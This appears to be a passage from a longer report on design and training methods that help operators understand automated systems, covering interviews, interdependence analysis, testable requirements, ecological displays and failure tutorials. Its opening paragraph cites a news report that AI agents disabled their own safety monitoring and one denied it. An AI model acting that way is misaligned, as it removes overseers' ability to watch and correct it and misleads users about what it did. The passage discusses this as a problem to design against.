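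When an AI agent describes its own actions, the user may have nothing to check the description against. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied doing so. If a user asked such an agent to explain further, it could add more false detail.

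## How can design and training support sensemaking?

A user who can't rely on an AI agent's account of its actions needs another way to check them, and someone has to build it in before the agent starts work. Cognitive systems engineering offers methods for this, from interviews with operators to tutorials about a machine's failures. Researchers have tested a few of these in experiments, while the evidence for others is that practitioners tried them and found them useful.

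### Asking operators what they need to know

Designers often begin by interviewing people who already do the job. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure for interviews of about 90 minutes. It was written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system, asks which parts of the job are hardest and, if there is time, asks about a difficult incident. The remaining hour is for narrower questions, such as when the person was last confused about what their system was doing, in what conditions it gives unreliable information, and what signs people learn to pick up that things are going wrong.

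The guide recommends at least three interviews for each role. Analysts then sort the answers under themes such as observability, predictability, directability and calibrated trust, and turn them into requirements. One interviewee wanted to be able to override an Army planning tool's analysis of a route because a dry creek bed may become impassable after three days of rain. An engineer could turn this into a requirement that the tool let a planner close a route and recalculate the plan without it.

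To help with this step, McDermott and colleagues drew up more than a hundred general requirements from published research. For example, a system shall show its operator when it is reliable, point out information it did not consider, and let the operator take over. Engineers can't use the list as it stands. One item requires a system to be predictable "under all circumstances", which nobody could test. Other requirements conflict, such as alerting the operator to any abnormal behaviour and minimising false alarms. McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their requirements may conflict, because no single system needs all of them.

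MITRE tried a related checklist in 2017 on a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. It found that the software sometimes started a manoeuvre by itself without showing why, and that a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. These findings are useful, but the trial didn't test whether fixing the problems helped operators.

Interviews also miss what operators don't know. The refinery's drone operator could have talked for 90 minutes about wind and batteries without mentioning the site map.

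### Interdependence analysis

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed interdependence analysis in *Coactive Design* to help engineers put observability, predictability and directability into practice. Because the analysis starts from the task, it can uncover needs that no interviewee thinks to mention.

The designer breaks the task into steps and lists what each one requires, such as sensing, interpreting or deciding. The designer then rates how well the person or the machine could perform each step, and how much the other could help. The ratings are colours, which mean different things for the performer and the helper.

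| Colour | For the performer | For the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Can make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Can make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Has to help |
| Red | Can't do it | Can't help |

Suppose a forklift in the cold store stops at a patch on the floor. The supervisor is in an office and sees the aisle only through the forklift's camera. The designer considers two arrangements, one in which the forklift is the performer and one in which the supervisor is.

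| Step | Forklift performs | Supervisor helps | Supervisor performs | Forklift helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the patch | Green: the laser scanner detects it | Red: has no other view | Orange: can't see the aisle directly | Orange: has to send a picture |
| Judge whether it is safe to cross | Yellow: sometimes takes a puddle for ice | Yellow: can often recognise a puddle | Yellow: ice may not show on camera | Yellow: can add the laser reading |
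| Choose a route | Green | Green: knows which load is urgent | Green | Green: finds the shortest detour |
| Drive it | Green | Red | Red: has no remote steering | Red |

There is only one option in the last row, so the engineers have to make the driving reliable without help. In the second row, neither party is fully reliable alone but each can help the other, so it is worth designing for them to work together. The supervisor needs to see the picture and the laser reading (observability), and to know when the truck will ask for help and what it will do while it waits (predictability). The supervisor's answer also has to change what the truck does (directability).

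Whether people will help depends on their willingness and on outside conditions as well as their ability. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) adds ratings for both. A person may be happy to carry a heavy box with a robot but find it annoying to share a light one. In the cold store, a supervisor who can recognise a puddle may still ignore the truck's requests during a busy hour, and site rules may forbid crossing ice at all. Centeio Jorge and colleagues evaluated their version with two paired interviews and a focus group of five people, which can show whether experts understand the table but not whether it leads to better teams.

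The original method has a more impressive record, though not from a controlled study. Johnson and colleagues used it to prepare for the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 DARPA contest in which operators controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. Their team came first among 26 qualifiers, completing 52 of 60 tasks, while the runner-up completed 39. The contest limited data to encourage autonomy, but the team put much of its effort into helping the operator and robot work together. A talented team might have won with another method, and Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have come up with the same features.

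The team's attempt to automate part of one task is better evidence, because they could compare several designs. The robot had to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it from start to finish, but the replay kept failing. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the automation gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the recording and see each action in advance, but this wasn't enough because any failure meant starting again. Finally, they let the operator change, repeat or skip a step.

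In the contest, the team used 50 such recordings across five hose runs. Half ran without intervention, and the operator recovered from all eight that failed. The operator used an easy drag-and-drop control for 99% of arm commands but had to control individual joints for the other 1%. If a designer had removed joint control because it was rarely used, the team would have failed three of the five runs.

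### Making "human in the loop" testable

Project documents often require designers to "keep the human in the loop", but the phrase is too vague for a tester to tell whether a system meets the requirement. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes two arrangements for a walking robot that both fit the phrase but give the operator very different jobs. During development, a person had to approve the robot's plans before it could proceed, which let the team catch failures early. Later, the robot could keep replanning as it walked, and an operator could step in.

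The second row of the table supplies the missing detail for the forklift. A testable version might read as follows, though a real warehouse would have to choose its own numbers.

- When a truck is less than 95% confident that a patch is safe to cross, it shall stop and, within two seconds, show the supervisor a picture, the laser reading and a proposed detour.
- The truck shall cross, wait or take the detour as the supervisor directs. If it gets no answer in 60 seconds, it shall take the detour.
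- In a trial where each supervisor watches 12 trucks, supervisors shall refuse to let a truck cross at least 90% of icy patches, and shall allow it to cross at least 80% of harmless ones, answering within 30 seconds.

The third part tests whether people understand what they see, as the Auto-GCAS engineers did when they measured how late pilots would pull up. The test needs both percentages, because a supervisor could catch all the ice by refusing every request. The trial also has to be large enough. If supervisors correctly refused 29 icy patches in a row, the warehouse could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of icy patches, provided the cases were independent and typical.

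A tester can also check whether the supervisor will have time to answer the trucks' requests. If each of 12 trucks sends two requests an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, answering will take 12 minutes of every hour. If an update makes the trucks more cautious and each sends ten requests an hour, answering will take the whole hour.

This division of work is common when robots fail. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), the robot usually detects the failure, a person usually chooses the response, and the two share in carrying it out. This depends on the robot detecting the failure, so it would not have helped with the rust model, which did not detect that it had missed anything.

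### Displays for events nobody foresaw

Requirements like these cover events the designer has thought of. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, is meant to help with the rest. Designers using this approach first work out the constraints on the process, such as physical laws and the purposes of the equipment, and then make them visible to the operator. An operator who can see that a process is breaking a constraint can tell that something is wrong, even if nobody predicted that fault.

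In Bainbridge's example of a leaking tank, the controller hides the leak by opening a valve further. A conventional screen shows a steady level, which looks normal. An ecological display would also show the inflow and outflow as two bars joined by a line. When the level is steady, the flows should be equal and the line horizontal. If 50 litres a minute flow in and 42 flow out, the line slopes, and the operator can see that eight litres a minute are unaccounted for.

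The slope alerts the operator to an anomaly much sooner than the level would, but the operator still has to find the cause, which might be a leak or a faulty flow meter. Much of the early testing used a simulated pair of water tanks. Later studies put professional operators in realistic simulators, and the benefits tended to be clearest for unfamiliar faults.

The method suits physical processes better than learned software. Water in a tank obeys conservation of mass, but no comparable law governs how a rust-detection model responds to a blue tag. An ecological display could show a forklift's stopping distance on a slippery floor, but it would be much harder to show whether the forklift's detector had classified the floor correctly.

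*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) gives 14 more general heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging a design. It refers to three heuristics for sensemaking but describes only two. The first is to match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the situation. A number or a pop-up warning is fine for a simple fact, such as a low battery. When a situation is complex and uncertain, people need graphs that show continuous changes and stay on the screen, because a pop-up appears only if a designer foresaw the condition that triggers it.

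The second is to put data in context by showing them alongside past values, expected values and related measurements. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner in hospital whose slow resting heart rate keeps setting off an alarm. A nurse who can see the patient's normal rate will realise that the alarm threshold is wrong for this person.

A closely related heuristic, which the paper lists under detecting events, is to arrange data so that they form patterns. People can then notice that a pattern looks wrong before they know why. At the refinery, a site plan marked with where the drone turned back each day would have shown it stopping at the same place every morning. Gusts are unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the operator might have questioned the wind explanation before the first calm day.

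The heuristics come from a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs, and 13 others used a revised version to evaluate two technologies each. Their comments led to clearer wording. But the researchers didn't compare operators using displays that followed the heuristics with operators using other displays.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Even with good displays, users still have to discover a system's weaknesses themselves, often by making mistakes. A Cognitive Tutorial is meant to teach these weaknesses in advance. ShadowBox Training's *AIQ* describes it as an introduction that gives users a better mental model of an AI system, and also lists a "Self-Explaining Scorecard" for rating techniques that make AI more explainable.

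*Explicit Rule Learning* (Linja, 2023) tested one form of tutorial in five experiments. Learners first read a one-page card with a rule about the system, such as a condition in which it usually makes a certain mistake. The card also shows how often the rule holds, with examples of when it does and doesn't apply. Learners then practise predicting what the system will do, and get an explanation after each answer.

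The first four experiments used software that identifies handwritten digits. Students saw a digit, such as a 4, and predicted whether the software would label it correctly or mistake it for another, such as a 9. In the first, 58 students studied only examples of the software's successes and failures, and their predictions were correct 51–56% of the time. The later experiments compared these examples with rules and practice.

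| Experiment | No training | Examples only | Card only | Practice only | Card and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 65% | 69% | – | 73% | 73% |
| Third | 73% | 81% | – | 87% | 92% |
| Fourth | 74% | – | 85% | 88% | 91% |

Before the third experiment, Linja removed digits that fitted more than one rule. Scores rose even among students without training, so the test had become easier. The gains from training also grew. Like the results of Stringham and colleagues, this suggests that rules are most useful when it is obvious which one applies. Real cases are often ambiguous, so the 91% and 92% scores probably overstate how well people would do at work.

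Practice accounted for most of the benefit. In the fourth experiment, students who had both the card and practice did not score significantly higher than those who had practice alone. A trainer short of time should therefore keep the practice questions.

The test also contained far more failures than a user would encounter. The software was right about 89% of the time, but Linja chose cases so that it was right in half of them, and told the students the proportion. If students still caught 91% of failures and wrongly flagged 9% of successes in ordinary use, only about 55% of the cases they flagged would be failures. Their overall accuracy would be 91%, barely better than the 89% they would get by always assuming the software was right.

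For the fifth experiment, Linja switched to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. Forty-seven students, all licensed drivers, each learned two of four rules, two of which were about the car driving in an unexpected lane and two about it hesitating at stops and turns. The students then watched 12 video clips covering all four rules. Each clip stopped partway, and the students wrote down what they thought the car would do next. They scored 30% higher on the rules they had learned than on those they had not.

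This is good evidence that people can learn a few of the car's specific weaknesses in less than an hour. It is weaker evidence that they understand the car in general, because the students were tested on new examples of behaviour they had just studied. None of them had to notice a problem during a long, uneventful drive and take over in time.

The students' average trust fell from 3.07 to 2.70 on a scale that ran up to 6. Linja expected this because the training concentrated on failures and the test included failures the students had not learned about. Lower trust is an improvement only if trust was too high before, and the experiment didn't measure whether the students would rely on the car more appropriately. An operator who learns only about failures may stop using a system where it works well, so a tutorial should also cover what the system does reliably. The agent manual that Search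 proposes for military pilots would cover both.

### Practising failures and reviewing them

Operators also have to act on what they know, which they can practice with planned failures. An instructor introduces a fault into a simulator or a controlled exercise, and the operator has to notice it, diagnose it and recover. An instructor on the Aratere could have set the wheel and rudders more than 2 degrees apart and asked the crew to take over from the autopilot. The crew would have learned in open water that pressing the button once didn't always work.

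Instructors should vary the faults they use in training. In the Marine training experiments, practice helped only with the same kind of trap. If the same is true of operators, a ferry crew that rehearses one steering failure every three months will get better at handling that failure but may be no better prepared for another. Some exercises should also contain no fault, because otherwise operators learn that every odd reading in training is real. Patriot crews, for example, needed practice with false threats.

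After an exercise or a real surprise, the team can hold an after-action review, a method the US Army popularized. The participants discuss what they expected, what happened, why the two differed and what to do next time. Studies of human teams generally find that structured reviews improve later performance, though this doesn't show that the reviews improve people's mental models of machines.

The first question is especially useful because its answer records the frame people were using. It works best if they write down their expectations before they learn the cause, since hindsight will otherwise make the right answer seem obvious. On the calm Friday, the drone operator could have written, "No wind, so it should finish the loop." Comparing that note with the flight log would have shown which belief was wrong. For a learned system, a developer may also need to join the review, because operators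 may be unable to answer the third question.

### Keeping people's understanding up to date

A system update can make all this training wrong. One of McDermott and colleagues' requirements is that a system direct its operator's attention to changes in its behaviour. A useful notice describes the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A list of new features or a higher accuracy score doesn't draw attention to these changes.

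The rust model's developer could find an update's new errors by running both versions on the same 1,000 photographs. Suppose the new version corrects 60 old errors and makes 15 new ones, mostly on galvanised pipes. Accuracy has risen by 4.5 percentage points, but the inspectors most need to know about the new errors on galvanised pipes. The developer could put a few of those 15 photographs into a short practice test, as Linja's results suggest.

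Developers can't test every condition, so users also need a way to pool what they find. Linja got the Tesla rules from social media posts that drivers wrote, without being asked, about the system's behaviour in the first six weeks of its wider release in 2021. The researchers extracted 273 statements about particular events from these posts. The most common complaints were about lane use (71) and unexpected stopping or slowing (43). Linja argues that drivers have less reason than a manufacturer to play down a system's limits.

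Pooling fault reports across sites helps because some faults are too rare for staff at any one site to recognize as a pattern. If a forklift fault occurs once in 2,000 trips and a warehouse makes 200 trips a day, its staff will see the fault about every ten days and may dismiss it each time. A vendor with 50 such warehouses could receive five reports a day.

A record like this can't measure how often a system fails, however, because people post about surprises, not uneventful trips. It also becomes outdated. A driver who learned the 2021 rules today might expect hesitation that later software no longer shows. Each entry therefore needs a date, a software version and the conditions at the time.

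To make a report useful to developers, the operator should also say what they expected. "The truck stopped in aisle nine" might describe normal behaviour, but adding "although the floor was dry and the route was clear" gives the developer something to test. The system can attach its own log. The developer should then reply with the cause, or at least with what they have ruled out. The Aratere's crew found that reassurance wasn't enough when they reported alarms.

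*Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work* proposes a shared workspace that could support this exchange by recording who contributed each idea and on what evidence, and by keeping competing explanations separate until people have compared them. A refinery could keep both "gusts" and "new site map" as open explanations instead of accepting the first plausible one. The proposal is for office work, and nobody has tested it. The paper also cites a finding by Sharma and Furnas that people have more trouble building on a colleague's early, unstructured notes than on later, more coherent ones. This is a reason to give operators a short form rather than an empty text box.

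Even a good reporting system will miss failures that surprise nobody. An inspector who never looks at a photograph can't report that the model missed the rust in it, so the refinery would also need to check a random sample of the joints the model passed. Checking 50 photographs a day at 40 seconds each would take about 33 minutes.

### Cost, clutter and thin evidence

Engineers can reasonably object that these methods take too much time. A system with three roles needs at least nine interviews, or 13.5 hours of experts' time, and McDermott and colleagues warn that the analysis takes a long time too. They suggest concentrating on the most relevant themes, and used only six of the ten for an Army tool. Johnson and colleagues argue that their analysis saved time overall. They had nine months to prepare for the contest, and because the table showed that a person could easily recognise the hose,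 they didn't build software to do it. This is the winning team's own account, and the saving depends on having an operator available, so a company that wants one person to supervise 50 robots may have to build the software anyway.

Designers who follow the advice too eagerly can also overload the operator. The Army aviators in the experiment by Vogl and colleagues understood the situation better without an extra panel about the automation. Johnson and colleagues say designers should provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen working relationship needs. In the forklift example, the supervisor needs the laser reading from the truck that asks about a patch, but not readings from the other 11. This rule is sensible for foreseen events but fits less well with ecological displays, which show more than any known task requires so that people can deal with unknown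 ones. Designers can reduce the conflict by combining measurements into a pattern, such as the sloping line, that an operator can take in at a glance.

The small samples are harder to defend. Nine people discussed the interdependence table with trust ratings, 21 practitioners commented on the joint activity heuristics, and the best result for interdependence analysis comes from one team in one contest. Linja's experiments were properly controlled, but the participants were students. Small samples are partly justified because designers often have only a few experts to consult, and a handful of users can reveal a serious flaw. But finding a flaw doesn't show that a method produces better systems. To test that, researchers would need to give the same task to several design teams, some using the method and some not, and then test operators on the resulting systems.

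Such trials would also have to separate the effect of the design from the effect of practice. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends that researchers report how much people and robots have trained together and how much extra coordination a new pairing needs, and that they identify gains that come from people changing their own behaviour. A forklift display might appear to work well only because the supervisors in the trial had spent a month learning to compensate for it.

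A method also has no effect if engineers don't use it. McDermott and colleagues wrote in 2018 that developers rarely used the existing guidance to design operational systems, and Jalaeian and colleagues still described a significant gap between theory and practice in 2025. Both groups responded by making the advice shorter and more concrete. Some robotics researchers regularly use interdependence analysis. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the analysis's colours to a humanoid robot opening a door, to show which parts of the system need work. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a thesis, bases its operator interfaces on the same principles. These researchers see their robots fail, so they soon find out when an operator can't see or correct a problem. The developers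 of a warehouse system may never watch anyone use it at night, and are more likely to do the analysis if the customer writes a testable requirement into the contract.
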